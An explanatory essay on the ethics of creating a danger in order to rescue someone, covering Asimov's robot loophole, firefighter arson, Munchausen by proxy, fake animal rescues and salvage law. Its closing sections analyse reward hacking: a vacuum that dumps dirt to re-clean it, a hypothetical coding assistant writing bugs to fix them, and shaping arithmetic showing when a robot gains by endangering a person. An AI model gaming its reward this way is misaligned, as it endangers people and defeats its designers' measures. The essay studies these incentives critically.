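# Creating a Danger in Order to Rescue Someone from It: Ethics and Responsibility

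## What does it mean to create a danger in order to rescue someone from it?

A staged rescue means putting someone in real danger in order to then prevent the harm. Firefighters who light fires so that they can put them out are a familiar example. Moral philosophers, criminal lawyers and people who design machines to judge their own actions have worked on parts of the problem, such as what a person owes to someone he has put at risk. A case from Isaac Asimov's 1947 story "Little Lost Robot", collected in *I, Robot*, brings these parts together. A character imagines a robot that drops a heavy weight over a man, knowing it can catch the weight in time, and then decides not to catch it.

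### The falling weight

Asimov's robots obey three built-in laws. In its standard wording, the First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm" (quoted in Clarke, 1993, *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*). The Second Law requires obedience, the Third requires self-preservation, and each gives way to the laws above it.

At Hyper Base, a research station among the asteroids, the words about inaction caused trouble. The physicists there sometimes had to stand for a short time in a gamma field too weak to hurt them. Robots dashed in to drag them out, and the stronger fields destroyed the robots' brains on the way. Arguing did not help: the robots replied that a man who could safely stay for half an hour might forget and stay for an hour. So the government had the manufacturer build a few robots with a shortened law. Major-General Kallner,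 who heads the project, recites it as "No robot may harm a human being", and that is the whole of it. (He has "harm" where the standard text has "injure". Little hangs on this, since neither word settles whether putting someone at risk counts.)

An angry young physicist, Gerald Black, tells one of the modified robots to lose itself, and it hides among sixty-two identical robots that have the full law. The company sends Susan Calvin, its robopsychologist, and Peter Bogert, a mathematician. Bogert thinks the robot is harmless and challenges Calvin to name one way it could hurt anyone.

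Calvin argues that a robot can drop a weight over a man without breaking the shortened law if it knows it is strong and fast enough to snatch the weight away before it lands. Once it lets go, the robot is "no longer the active medium", because only gravity is at work. It can then change its mind, do nothing, and let the weight strike him. Bogert calls this an awful stretch of imagination, and Calvin replies that her profession sometimes requires one.

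Each step is hard to fault on its own, because nobody has been harmed when the robot lets go, and the robot is standing still at impact. Together the two steps kill a man, even though the robot never breaks its law.

Calvin words the first step loosely, requiring only that the robot know it *can* catch the weight. If that were enough, even a robot that had already decided to let the man die could lawfully drop the weight, and it would not need to change its mind afterward. The more charitable reading is that the drop is harmless because the robot can catch the weight and will. On that reading, whether the drop is harmless depends on a prediction about the robot's own later conduct, and the rest of Calvin's argument is about that prediction turning out false.

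Restoring the missing words would not settle the whole case either. A robot with the full First Law would have to catch the weight, but whether it may drop the weight at all still depends on whether dropping something heavy towards a man's head and then stopping it counts as harming him. The ordinary robots at Hyper Base, who would not let a person spend half an hour in a weak gamma field, would presumably refuse. Yet Clarke points out that a robot in Asimov's fiction is useless unless it accepts some risk to people. In "Robbie", the earliest of the stories, the robot snatches a small girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. Anyone who formalizes the First Law has to decide how much risk is tolerable.

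### Two times and an outcome

In every staged rescue, the agent creates a danger at a time T1 and can still avert the harm at a later time T2. The agent then averts the harm, tries and fails, or does not try. An ordinary rescuer has no part in creating the danger and becomes involved only at T2. Someone who fires a gun at a man usually has no T2, because he cannot call the bullet back.

Between T1 and T2 the victim bears a self-mediated risk, one whose outcome depends on what the agent later chooses to do. Let *c* be the probability that the agent will be able to avert the harm at T2, and *w* the probability that it will do so if it is able. Leaving aside help from others, the probability of harm is 1 − *cw*. Calvin stipulates a robot for which *c* is practically 1. If *w* is 0.9, the man has a one in ten chance of being killed by the falling weight, even though the robot is practically certain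 to be able to catch it. An engineer can estimate *c*, but not *w*, by timing the robot's arm, and the agent's own confidence in *w* at T1 may be misplaced.

The two times also explain why Calvin's second step is tempting. Philosophers distinguish doing harm, which is bringing it about, from allowing harm, which is failing to prevent it, and many hold that doing is harder to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out several ways to draw this distinction, including Philippa Foot's, which looks at the sequence of events that leads to the harm. On her account, an agent does harm by starting the sequence or by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped, and allows harm by removing a barrier to the sequence or by forbearing to prevent it. Calvin's robot starts the sequence at T1 and forbears to prevent it at T2, so on Foot's account it both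 does and allows harm.

Alan Donagan proposed a different test, which depends on whether the harm would have come about if the agent had not acted at the relevant moment, as though asleep. If the robot had been put to sleep just before T1, the weight would have stayed where it was, so the robot did the harm. If it had been put to sleep just before T2, the man would have died anyway, so the robot merely allowed the harm. Calvin gets her result by applying the test only at T2. Failing to stop a harm that one's own earlier act has set in motion is called letting oneself do harm, and Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, classes it as a non-standard case of allowing.

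The robot's conduct looks worse on Warren Quinn's account, even at T2. Quinn imagines a passenger who could stop a train but lets it run over someone tied to the track because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn holds that this passenger kills, since the train acts as his agent. A falling weight can likewise act as the agent of a robot that wants the man crushed.

### What can change from case to case

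The humans in the story also stage a rescue. To find the hidden robot, they seat a man inside a ring of stalls and drop a weight towards him ten times, and each time a force beam knocks it aside at the last moment. They expect to identify the modified robot because it will be slower to start moving. All sixty-three robots spring forward, and the test fails. This staged rescue has the same T1 and T2 as the case Calvin imagined, but hardly anyone would judge the two the same way, so some of the details must matter.

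One such detail is whether the danger is real. If the iron weight were painted foam, the man would still cower and still thank whoever saved him, though nothing was ever going to crush him. This is a sham rescue, which means pretending that someone is in danger in order to appear to save them. The only things left to object to are the deceit and the fright. Some cases are harder to classify. Calvin remarks that after the first drop the hidden robot must have seen that there was "no real danger to our subject", because the beam kept the weight from hitting him. But the weight was heavy and would have landed on him without the beam. It seems better to call a danger real whenever harm will follow unless someone or something intervenes, and to treat how reliable the intervention is as a separate question.

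That reliability has two sources, the *c* and the *w* of the arithmetic above. A force beam can fail only mechanically, so the man in the chair bears only that risk. The man under the weight the robot drops also bears the risk that the robot will change its mind. A rescue that was uncertain at T1 can also look certain afterwards, because ten catches in a row make the eleventh drop seem safer than anyone has shown it to be.

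Suppose next that the weight slips from the robot's grip. Once it falls, the physics and the robot's options are the same as in Calvin's case. But the robot is not staging a rescue, because in a staged rescue the catch is part of the plan at T1. Some cases are mixed. A robot might drop the weight in anger and think of catching it only on the way down, or fumble it by accident and then delay the catch to make it look better. The story itself ends with a danger that nobody planned. A last test exposes the robot, which advances on Calvin and forces her to the ground. Black floods the spot with gamma rays for five seconds, enough to destroy the robot but too little to hurt her. He and Calvin had arranged the test together, so he saves her from a danger he unintentionally helped create.

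In that test Calvin chose to sit in the chair, knowing about the weight and the beam, because she wanted to watch the robots closely. The man in her imagined case doesn't know about the weight and hasn't chosen to sit under it. Quinn thinks the right not to be harmed matters because it gives a person a say over what happens to his own body, and he takes the right to hold unless the person wishes to be harmed. Someone who agrees to sit under the weight has used that say, but someone who doesn't know about the weight has had no chance to, even if the robot catches it. Quinn writes about harm, so applying his point to risk takes a further argument. Calvin's consent was also limited, because she agreed to the weight but not to the robot laying hands on her.

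Finally, agents differ in what they want. Some want praise. A tow-truck driver who scatters nails on the road wants pay, and a bodyguard whose contract is about to run out may want to prove that he is needed. An agent may also want the victim's own good, like a swimming teacher who lets go of a pupil in deep water so that she finds out she can float. Calvin and her colleagues want information. The robot, on her diagnosis, resents taking orders from beings it considers inferior, and Black's insults have made it more anxious to prove itself. Motive affects *w* and how often the danger recurs, though not the weight or the height of the drop. An agent paid for each rescue has good reason both to catch the weight and to drop it again, while an agent that wants to show its power over someone can do so by not catching it.

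### The terms that the case requires

Safety regulators distinguish "hazard" from "risk", though ordinary speech barely does. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Managing risk in the workplace* defines a hazard as anything with the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the possibility of harm when people meet the hazard. The Irish regulator's guidance, HSA's *Hazard and Risk*, gives the example of a puddle in a room. A barrier across the entrance leaves the hazard in place but makes the risk minimal. Similarly, a weight hanging over an empty chair is a hazard, and the risk begins when someone sits down. "Risk" also has several technical uses, and Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists among them the unwanted event itself, its cause, its probability and its statistical expected value. Probability is the useful sense for staged rescue, because it can describe what happens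 to a person even when the rescue succeeds. He has undergone a risk imposition, meaning that someone acted so that he became more likely to be harmed, whether or not harm followed.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm is clear enough in typical cases. Pushing a man's head under water is doing harm, and leaving a life preserver on its hook while he drowns is allowing it. Someone can do harm even when the harm was not certain. A poisoner whose doses had a 20 per cent chance of failing still kills if they work, and a robot that drops a weight it is very likely to catch may still kill the man underneath.

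Someone who intends a harm aims at it, rather than only expecting it as someone who foresees it does. A driver who swerves into one person to avoid killing several foresees a death without intending it. A relative who leaves a child to drown to gain an inheritance intends the death, even though he only allows it. An agent that stages a rescue in good faith intends the danger and, at most, foresees that it may cause harm.

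An act can be wrong without its agent being blameworthy, as when a nurse gives the wrong drug from a bottle that someone else mislabelled. In a subtler example from Quinn, a person's right to keep the police out of his house is easier to override than his right to keep out other citizens, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, morally worse than one by another citizen. Quinn thinks blame depends far more on motive and expected harm than on how much it takes to justify an act.

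Someone is causally responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it, and morally responsible if they are properly answerable for it. A sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp is only causally responsible. Standing still doesn't rule out either kind of responsibility, though Calvin's remark about the active medium may suggest that it does for a robot. If the owner of a houseplant doesn't water it for a month, we hold him responsible for its death, and on most current accounts of causation his failure to water it is among the causes. Jonathan Bennett made the general point that only a muddle could make "I could have prevented it, but I did not" resemble "I had nothing to do with it".

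### Separating the questions

These terms separate the falling weight case into three questions. One is whether the drop is wrong, which concerns T1. The agent has to settle this before anyone knows the outcome, so a successful catch cannot make the drop permissible, though a well-founded expectation of one might.

Whether the catch earns credit is a question about T2, and the answer depends on the baseline, the situation to which we compare the outcome. The man is far better off than if the robot had stood still while the weight fell, but no better off than if it had never dropped it. Someone could think the drop outrageous and still admire the catch, or could refuse to thank a rescuer for removing a threat he had created.

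Responsibility for the weight hitting someone is harder to assign when the agent is a machine. Black is afraid of being blamed for the robot's disappearance, but Calvin tells him there is no question of blame, since the robot "acted as it did because of what it is". If that is right, responsibility must lie with the people who made the robot what it is or gave it its orders. Yet when these people argue over destroying the robots, none of them claims to be responsible to the man in the chair. Bogert says he is responsible to the company's management, Kallner says he is responsible to the World Co-ordinator, and Calvin says she never approved the manufacture of modified robots.

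## Why do people and machines create dangers that they then remove?

Rescuers usually gain something from a rescue, such as admiration, wages, donations or the chance to keep a job they were about to lose. They usually lose nothing by creating the danger, as long as nobody finds out they caused it. So the more danger there is, the more they gain, even if they wish nobody harm. The same is true of a machine whose designers reward it for fixing problems. Human cases are harder to interpret than machine ones because investigators seldom know for certain why a person created the danger.

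### Firefighters who light fires

The U.S. Fire Administration's *Firefighter Arson* (2003) describes a firefighter in North Carolina who would set fire to a house with a family inside, then return and rescue them. This is a staged rescue in the strict sense, but most cases are less clear-cut. A young volunteer sets fire to a rubbish heap, a field or an empty building, then returns to the station and goes out with his crew to fight the fire. The fire mainly endangers property and the people who come to help.

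Nobody keeps a national count of fires set by firefighters in the United States. Federal databases record arson but don't separate out these fires, and fire records rarely include a suspect's occupation. Anyone compiling a count would have to wait for a confession or a guilty verdict in each case, which can take years.

A figure of about 100 convictions a year circulates anyway, and it comes from Edward Nordskog, a veteran arson investigator. FireRescue1's *Expert* quotes him as telling the Canadian broadcaster CBC that courts in North America convict roughly 100 firefighters every year, and its summary line makes this "more than 100". But Paddison's *Why do arsonists set fires?*, a 2025 CNN article, gives his figure as roughly 100 firefighters *arrested* each year, and compares it with the number of firefighters in the United States alone. The National Volunteer Fire Council (NVFC), which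 represents volunteer firefighters, makes a weaker claim. According to its *Firefighter Arson*, the number of media reports suggests that there are "likely over 100 arrests per year". The web page for the NVFC's *Report on the Firefighter Arson Problem* (2015) leaves out the "likely" and the mention of media reports.

Not every arrest leads to a conviction, and it is hard to see how anyone could have counted the convictions. In the same CBC interview, Nordskog complained that the authorities sometimes keep no records of arsonists, and that the records they do keep don't distinguish firefighters from others. The best-supported claim, based on news reports, is that American police arrest somewhat more than a hundred firefighters a year for arson, or about one in ten thousand of the country's more than one million firefighters. The true number of offenders could be higher, since newspapers miss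 some arrests and many arsonists are never caught, or lower, since some of the people arrested will be innocent.

Yearly counts for single states suggest how unsteady any national figure must be. South Carolina recorded 47 arrests of firefighters for arson in 1994, 30 in 1995 and three in 1996. The U.S. Fire Administration reports that the state's awareness training was hailed as an outstanding success. But the training followed a statewide teleconference in 1996, so it cannot explain the earlier fall from 47 to 30. Publicity from the state's earlier inquiries may have had some effect, or 1994 may have been a bad year.

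In New South Wales, a police task force investigated some 1,500 suspicious fires between 2001 and 2004 and charged 50 people. According to the Australian Institute of Criminology, eleven of them were volunteer firefighters, out of a rural fire service with 69,000 members. So only about one volunteer in 6,300 was charged, but volunteers made up more than a fifth of the people charged. Nordskog told Paddison that he estimates roughly a third of serial wildland arsonists in the United States have some connection to the fire service. Firefighters may also be easier to catch than other arsonists, because someone who reports his own fires and then attends them leaves a trail.

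### What anyone knows about their motives

The FBI studied 25 cases of arson by firefighters in seven American states and one Canadian province in the early 1990s. The cases involved 75 firefighters and 182 fires. Excitement was the leading motive, especially among young firefighters who were keen to use their training and to look like heroes to their colleagues and their town. Most had been in their departments for less than three years. The sample includes only firefighters who were caught, so we can't learn much from it about careful arsonists.

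Many recruits join expecting drama and find very little. Nordskog says months can pass before a new firefighter sees a fire, and he blames boredom for much of the arson. *Arsonists Among Us*, a guide from the International Association of Fire Chiefs, relies on research indicating that most firefighter arsonists began setting fires only after joining a department. This fits Nordskog's explanation, since one would expect more of them to have started earlier if they had mainly joined to be near fires. The association therefore wants departments to tell recruits frankly how few fires they will see.

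Money is a motive in some cases. Some departments pay their members only when there is a call, and seasonal wildland crews may earn nothing between fires. In 2002 prosecutors charged an out-of-work temporary firefighter in Arizona with starting one of the largest wildfires on record. He would reportedly have earned eight dollars an hour fighting it. Others set fires to get a position. A former volunteer near Chattanooga, Tennessee, whose chief was reluctant to take him back, arranged with six other volunteers to burn a vacant house so that he could report the fire and regain the chief's confidence.

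Motives can also be mixed. ABC Audio's *Volunteer firefighter arrested for allegedly setting fires* (2026) covers a Pennsylvania volunteer whom police accuse of setting several fires over two days and responding to two of them with his company. According to the criminal complaint, he admitted setting the fires and said one was near property he believed belonged to an employer who had dismissed him in 2015. He has not entered a plea. If the complaint is accurate, he may have wanted revenge as well as the excitement of responding. An FBI agent who studied arson thought that revenge plays some part in every case, but a motive common to all arson can't explain why only a few firefighters set fires.

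The published profiles have a similar weakness. South Carolina's Forestry Commission and the FBI each profiled the typical offender as a white man between 17 and his mid-twenties with a troubled home, a poorly paid job and a strong interest in the fire service. Investigators found the profiles remarkably accurate for most known cases. But many young volunteers who never set fires must also fit much of that description, and without comparing the two groups, nobody can say which traits distinguish the offenders.

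Popular accounts often offer "hero syndrome" as the explanation, but the term is a name for a pattern of behaviour, not a recognised diagnosis. Saying that a man lit a fire because he had hero syndrome adds little to saying that he lit it and seemed to want praise. The term seems to have become common after the 1984 Olympics in Los Angeles, when a police officer said he had found a bomb on the Turkish team's bus, tore out its wires and ran with it onto a runway. The public hailed him as a hero until his colleagues arrested him the next day for planting it. The press called the bomb a hoax, and if it could not have exploded, this was a sham rescue. Investigators also use the term, and a Tennessee state memorandum lists it among the motives of volunteers who set fires.

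Whatever their motive, these rescuers often misjudge what they can control. The Tennessee volunteer who wanted his place back became trapped in the house as he lit it and died there. In Missouri in 2001, a volunteer firefighter named Travis Brown died when his tanker overturned on the way to a barn fire, and a volunteer from another department confessed to lighting it. Prosecutors added a second-degree murder charge. The barn fire itself might have been manageable. In the terms of the falling weight case, the arsonist may have fairly estimated *c*, the chance of being able to avert the harm, for the fire but left out the risk to everyone who would have to drive to it.

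### The Boston fires

The announced purpose of the best-known arson campaign by American firefighters and police officers was to reverse budget cuts, so it was not quite a staged rescue. In 1982 and 1983, a group of eight men in Boston, including firefighters, police officers and civilians, set between 163 and 260 fires in the city and nine surrounding communities. Massachusetts voters had approved Proposition 2½, a cap on property taxes, and the Boston Fire Department had shrunk from 2,000 firefighters to 1,400. The men first burned dumpsters, which attracted little attention, and later burned buildings. In July 1982 a local television station received a note in cut-out letters from a "Mr. Flare", who promised to continue until the city brought back its "deactivated police and fire equipment".

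Unlike the North Carolina arsonist, who needed his rescues to succeed, the Boston group needed theirs to go badly, or at least to look like more than a shrunken department could handle. The men removed fourteen fire alarm boxes near their targets so that the fires would do as much damage as possible. This deliberately made *c* smaller, and other people had to do the rescuing. The fires injured at least 270 people. In October 1982, the roof of a vacant Marine barracks collapsed under a crew that was cutting a hole in it, and two of the firefighters never fully recovered the use of their bodies.

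The budget may not have been the real reason. The fire commissioner, Leo Stapleton, pointed out that his department had laid off 257 men and that none of them had set a fire. He added that many of the fires came after June 1982, when the legislature had already voted for money to rehire people. Other firefighters remembered the group chasing fire engines before Proposition 2½ took effect. One member of the group testified that another supported the tax cap and hated both the police and the fire service. Gregory Bemis, a housing police sergeant whose fingerprint investigators found on the note, said in court that the main motive was publicity and that the group enjoyed its power over the city. But he also believed that the fires had got the rehiring law passed. Perhaps some of the men sincerely wanted to save jobs and others only used that as an excuse.

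### Carers who make a dependant ill

Medicine recognises one kind of manufactured need as a disorder. In factitious disorder imposed on another, formerly Munchausen syndrome by proxy, a carer invents, exaggerates or causes illness in someone else, usually a child, and presents that person to doctors as sick. The carer receives the diagnosis, not the child. The paediatrician Roy Meadow described two cases in *Munchausen Syndrome by Proxy* (1977). One mother tampered with her daughter's urine samples, and doctors put the girl through repeated admissions, X-rays and examinations under anaesthetic for a disease she did not have. The other gave her small son large amounts of salt, and he died.

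The first of those cases also complicates the distinction between staged and sham rescue, because a sham danger can become real once someone else tries to help. The illness was faked, but the doctors believed in it and gave treatment that carried real risks.

These cases also differ from the burning house in who does the rescuing. The carer usually leaves the treatment to doctors without telling them that she is causing the illness, the one fact that would let them end it. Some health workers have both caused the danger and attempted the rescue. The German nurse Niels Högel, for example, gave patients drugs that stopped their hearts so that he could try to revive them.

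Under the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual (2013), a clinician diagnosing factitious disorder imposed on another needs evidence that the carer is deceiving others even without an obvious external reward such as money. People commonly assume that the carer wants sympathy and attention, and some carers surely do, but the clinician doesn't have to establish this motive. An earlier edition's research criteria included the wish to occupy the sick role by proxy. Dropping that criterion makes sense, because a doctor can test a urine sample for tampering far more easily than he can find out what a mother hoped to gain.

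In *The Deceit Continues*, Mary Sheridan (2003) collected 451 cases from medical journals and found that about 6 per cent of the victims had died. Doctors are more likely to write up striking cases, so the true death rate may well be lower.

### Rescues filmed for an audience

Some people stage animal rescues on video to get attention online. In one type, which Tubefilter (2022) calls particularly popular, a puppy, kitten or small monkey sits in front of a Burmese python until a person steps in at the last second. The Social Media Animal Cruelty Coalition, an alliance of animal protection groups, has studied these videos. Asia for Animals' *Spot the Scam* explains that the coalition defines fake rescue content as content in which someone harms an animal or puts it in danger specifically to appear to rescue it, and earns money from likes, shares or direct donations.

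The danger in a "fake" rescue can be real. When the python is live and hungry, the rescue is staged, but the deceit is only about how the danger arose. Smearing mud on a healthy kitten and washing it off is closer to a sham.

The coalition collected 1,022 links to such videos over six weeks from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. World Animal Protection's *New report exposes dangerous fake animal rescues on social media* reports over 572 million views in total. That total covers only 605 of the links, according to a campaign by one of the contributing groups on The Petition Site, which gives the exact figure as 572,013,959, or roughly 945,000 views per link. A few very popular videos could account for much of that average.

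The numbers don't measure how common staged rescues are among all animal rescue videos, because campaigners searched for suspicious ones, and a single group, Lady Freethinker, contributed 417 of the links. The campaigners usually couldn't watch the filming either, so they describe the content as what "appears to be" staged. They have better evidence that the genre persists. In an interview for RSPCA Australia's *Animals on Social Media* (2026), Nicola O'Brien of the coalition said that the coalition was still finding lots of fake rescues on some of the biggest platforms.

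The person who pays for these rescue videos is not the one in danger. A kitten can't ask how it came to be in danger or judge whether its rescuer deserves thanks, as a family pulled from a burning house could. The viewer can't judge either, because they see only the take that the maker chose to upload. If the snake kills the kitten in one take, the maker can film another with a different kitten.

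### Paying for the rescue and not charging for the danger

The cases have little in common apart from the way the rewards fall. Suppose that a successful rescue is worth *r* to the agent, and that it succeeds with probability *p* (the *cw* of the falling weight case). Let *L* be what the agent itself loses if the rescue fails. Let *q* be the chance that somebody traces the danger back to the agent, and *P* the penalty if they do. Staging a rescue then pays whenever

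*pr* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *qP*.

The victim's loss enters this inequality only through *L*, if the agent cares about the victim, or through *P*, if the law holds the agent liable. A man who secretly lights fires keeps *q* small, and a man who thinks he is an excellent firefighter believes *p* is close to one. For both, the right-hand side is close to zero, so a small reward is enough.

Most firefighters face some version of this inequality and never set a fire. Conscience is part of *L*, and for nearly everyone it seems to be large enough to deter them. So the reward explains what a person could gain from a staged rescue, but not why a particular person goes through with one.

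Maritime law has to deal with the problem openly because it pays rescuers by design. Under the International Convention on Salvage of 1989, someone who saves a ship or its cargo from danger at sea can claim a reward, normally only if the operation has had a useful result. The people whose lives he saves owe him nothing. Tribunals set the reward based partly on the value of the property saved, the salvor's skill and the degree of danger. Since greater danger supports a larger reward, a dishonest salvor would have reason to put a ship in danger and to delay helping it.

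Under Article 18 of the 1989 Salvage Convention, a salvor may lose all or part of his payment to the extent that his own fault or neglect made the salvage necessary or more difficult, or if he is guilty of fraud or other dishonest conduct. A salvor whose tug negligently rams a freighter and then tows it to safety can't expect to profit from the tow. Because the rule also covers salvage made more difficult, it applies to a salvor who finds a real emergency and lets it get worse.

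William Landes and Richard Posner (1978), in *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers*, give an economic account of why such rewards exist. The captain of a sinking ship and the master of the only tug nearby cannot negotiate a fair price, because the captain would promise almost anything. Landes and Posner argue that a court can later set an award close to the price the two sides would have agreed on in calmer conditions. The prospect of that award keeps salvors equipped and willing to go out. On land, where rescue often takes a passer-by little effort, the law leaves much more to altruism, and a rescuer may get recognition rather than money.

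Their reasoning also supports Article 18. No shipowner bargaining in advance would agree to pay a tug operator for holing his ship and then patching it, so a court that awards what the parties would have agreed to should award nothing. Recognition is harder to regulate. A tribunal can withhold an award, but no court can stop bystanders from applauding a firefighter before they learn that he lit the fire.

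Withholding the award is also a limited deterrent, because a dishonest salvor loses it only if he is caught. If the chance of discovery is one in five, he still keeps the award four times out of five. To make the plan a losing one, the law has to add penalties such as damages or prison, or the salvor has to risk a loss of his own if the rescue fails.

### The cleaner that dumps its dirt

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* describes a robot vacuum cleaner with the same incentive. Its designer measures it by the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. Without hiding anything, the robot can raise its score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The designer wanted a clean floor but rewarded cleaning. Russell and Norvig recommend measuring the result one wants, in this case by giving points for each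 clean square at each moment. A programming assistant that scored a point for every bug it fixed, and lost none for the bugs it wrote, could likewise raise its score by writing bugs and then fixing them.

Even a simple program can learn to create a problem and then remove it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gradually learns to choose those that bring more reward. When the real goal is far off, designers often add small rewards for progress along the way, a practice called reward shaping. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes two cases in which this went wrong. A program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal was rewarded for moving towards it but not penalised for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. A simulated footballer rewarded for touching the ball learned to stay beside it and vibrate, touching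 it as often as possible. Nobody was in danger in either experiment, but both programs earned more reward by undoing their progress and making it again.

Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy is to charge for the loss of progress at the same rate as one pays for the gain. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which says roughly how good it is to be there. When the program moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives an extra reward

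*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot looks after one person, with Φ(safe) = 10, Φ(danger) = 0 and γ = 0.9. If the robot endangers the person, it receives 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. If it rescues the person at the next step, it receives 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, which is discounted to 8.1 because it comes a step later. The two steps together earn −10 + 8.1 = −1.9. If the robot simply keeps the person safe, each step earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and two steps earn −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9, so the robot gains nothing by staging a rescue.

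If the robot instead received a reward of 9 for the rescue and no penalty for creating the danger, each round of endangering and rescuing would be worth 8.1. A robot that repeated this forever would collect 8.1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 42.6, while a robot that kept the person safe would collect nothing.

The two paths earn the same total because the potentials of the intermediate states cancel when one adds up the discounted shaping rewards along any path. After *n* steps, only γ*ⁿ*Φ(*sₙ*) − Φ(*s₀*) is left. Two paths with the same start, end and length therefore earn the same total shaping reward, whatever happened in between. Ng and his colleagues proved that adding *F* to the original reward does not change which courses of action are best. They also proved that only shaping rewards of this form guarantee this when the designer knows nothing else about the problem.

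That guarantee has a drawback for people's safety. Over an unlimited run, the total discounted shaping reward is the same whether the robot never endangers a person or drops a weight on them and fails to save them. Suppose the rescue fails and the person stays harmed for good, in a state with potential 0. The robot receives −10 over the first two steps, compared with −1.9 for a successful rescue, and nothing afterwards. A robot that keeps the person safe receives −1 at every step, and those rewards, once discounted, also add up to −10. Giving the harmed state a lower potential does not help. If Φ(harmed) = −50, the robot receives −55 when the harm occurs and +5 at every later step, which again totals −10 after discounting.

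So potential-based shaping removes the extra reward that a careless shaping reward would give for a staged rescue, but any penalty for the harm must come from the original reward. If that penalty is large enough, the robot has a reason not to risk the person's life. If the original reward gives credit for rescues, as the cleaner's does for dirt, shaping preserves that incentive. Some researchers would instead discourage a machine from creating danger by penalising its side effects.

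The loss required depends on how good the robot is at rescuing. If nobody is checking, *q* in the inequality is zero. If the original reward also subtracts 100 for a harmed person and the rescue succeeds nine times out of ten, staging a rescue increases the robot's expected reward once the reward for it exceeds 100 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11. If the rescue succeeds 99 times out of a hundred, a reward of just over 1 is enough. A more capable rescuer will therefore create the danger for a smaller reward. The robot relies on its own estimate of *p*, which may be as mistaken as that of a volunteer who sets a fire.

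## Is rescue from a danger one has made morally different from ordinary rescue?

Two men are sitting at workbenches in separate rooms. In the first room, a heavy weight slips off a shelf, and a passing robot catches it just above the man's head. In the second, a robot drops an identical weight from the same height and catches it at the same point. Both catches take the same skill, and each saves a life. Most people would thank the first robot and be furious with the second, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why.

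### What each catch is worth

The useful way to compare the two robots is to ask what would have happened if each had done nothing at all. The first man would be dead, and the second would be fine. Comparing how each man was before with how he is now can't separate the robots. The second man gains his life if we measure from T2 and nothing if we measure from before T1, but the first man also gains nothing by that earlier measure, since he too was sitting safely at his bench a minute ago.

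Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends a general theory of this kind, the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone overall if and only if he would have been better off without it. The comparison is with the closest possible world where the event doesn't happen, which is the one that otherwise differs least from ours. If *W* is how well the man's life actually goes, and *W\** is how well it goes in that world, the event's effect on him is *W* − *W\**, and a negative effect is a harm.

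Suppose the second man has 40 years left to live, and ignore the fright. The effects, in years of life, are as follows.

| Event | The robot catches the weight | The robot changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| The drop | 0 | −40 |
| The catch, or the change of mind | +40 | −40 |
| Both together | 0 | −40 |

The rows don't sum, and they shouldn't, because each removes a different part of the history. Once the weight is in the air, the outcome depends entirely on what happens at T2. The catch therefore gave the man 40 years, even though the robot's conduct as a whole gave him nothing. For the passing robot in the first room, the bottom row would be +40.

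Hanna supports the middle figure in the last column with a much smaller case. Batman has bought golf clubs for Robin, and the Joker persuades him to keep them. If the Joker harms Robin by persuading Batman, Hanna argues, he does so only through Batman's change of mind, so the change of mind harms Robin too. The argument depends on how firm Batman's intention was. If he was always likely to keep the clubs out of selfishness, Robin might have gone without them anyway. Similarly, a robot that was never likely to catch the weight may have harmed nobody by changing its mind, but it would still have harmed the man by dropping the weight.

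Hanna also agrees with the philosopher Ben Bradley that an agent's intentions don't affect how much harm someone suffers. A boulder hurts equally whether it fell or somebody pushed it. By the same reasoning, the two catches benefit the two men equally, so something other than the benefit must explain the moral difference.

The right baseline depends on its purpose. An agent deciding at T2 whether to catch the weight should compare catching it with letting it land. But that baseline is a bad one for awarding praise or payment, because the agent can lower it at will by creating a danger. A robot that dropped a weight over someone every morning and then caught it could claim to have saved a life every day. Salvage law guards against this by reducing the award of a salvor who caused the emergency.

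### Duty and gratitude

One suggestion is that the bystander does more than he has to, while the agent who dropped the weight only does what he must. That is often true when the rescue is dangerous. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine notes that a passer-by need not risk his life to save a child from a pond, and few people would say the same of someone who had pushed the child in. But a strong robot can catch a weight easily and without risk, so the passing robot presumably had to catch it too. We would still thank it, or at least thank a person who did the same.

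Philosophers disagree about whether anyone owes gratitude for an act that was already a duty. Segal (2025), in *Gratitude for What We Are Owed*, argues that people sometimes do. A trained rescuer in a small boat sees a swimmer caught in a riptide and can save him without serious danger to herself. She has a duty to save him, but in Segal's view he still owes her gratitude because she acts out of good will, which the duty itself requires.

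Another of Segal's cases is closer to staged rescue. Someone at a party makes a joke that hurts a friend, hears about it afterwards and apologises sincerely. Segal holds that the friend owes gratitude for the apology, even though the joker caused the hurt and had a duty to apologise. If so, someone who causes a problem can still be owed gratitude for putting it right. That seems fair for a robot that accidentally lets a weight slip and lunges to catch it. But suppose the joker had told the joke so that he could make a moving apology the next day. His friend would owe him nothing, because the apology was never for the friend's sake, and planning a danger in order to rescue someone from it rules out gratitude in the same way.

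Other accounts of gratitude support this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude* distinguishes being grateful *to* someone from being grateful *that* something happened, which is little more than being glad of it. The second man can be very glad that the robot caught the weight without being grateful to the robot. Roslyn Weiss, cited in the same entry, holds that a benefactor who helps in order to demand a return is really making a loan. McConnell (2023) similarly thinks that a gift with strings attached creates no duty of gratitude. A staged rescuer offers worse terms than a lender, because the rescuer gives up nothing of his own.

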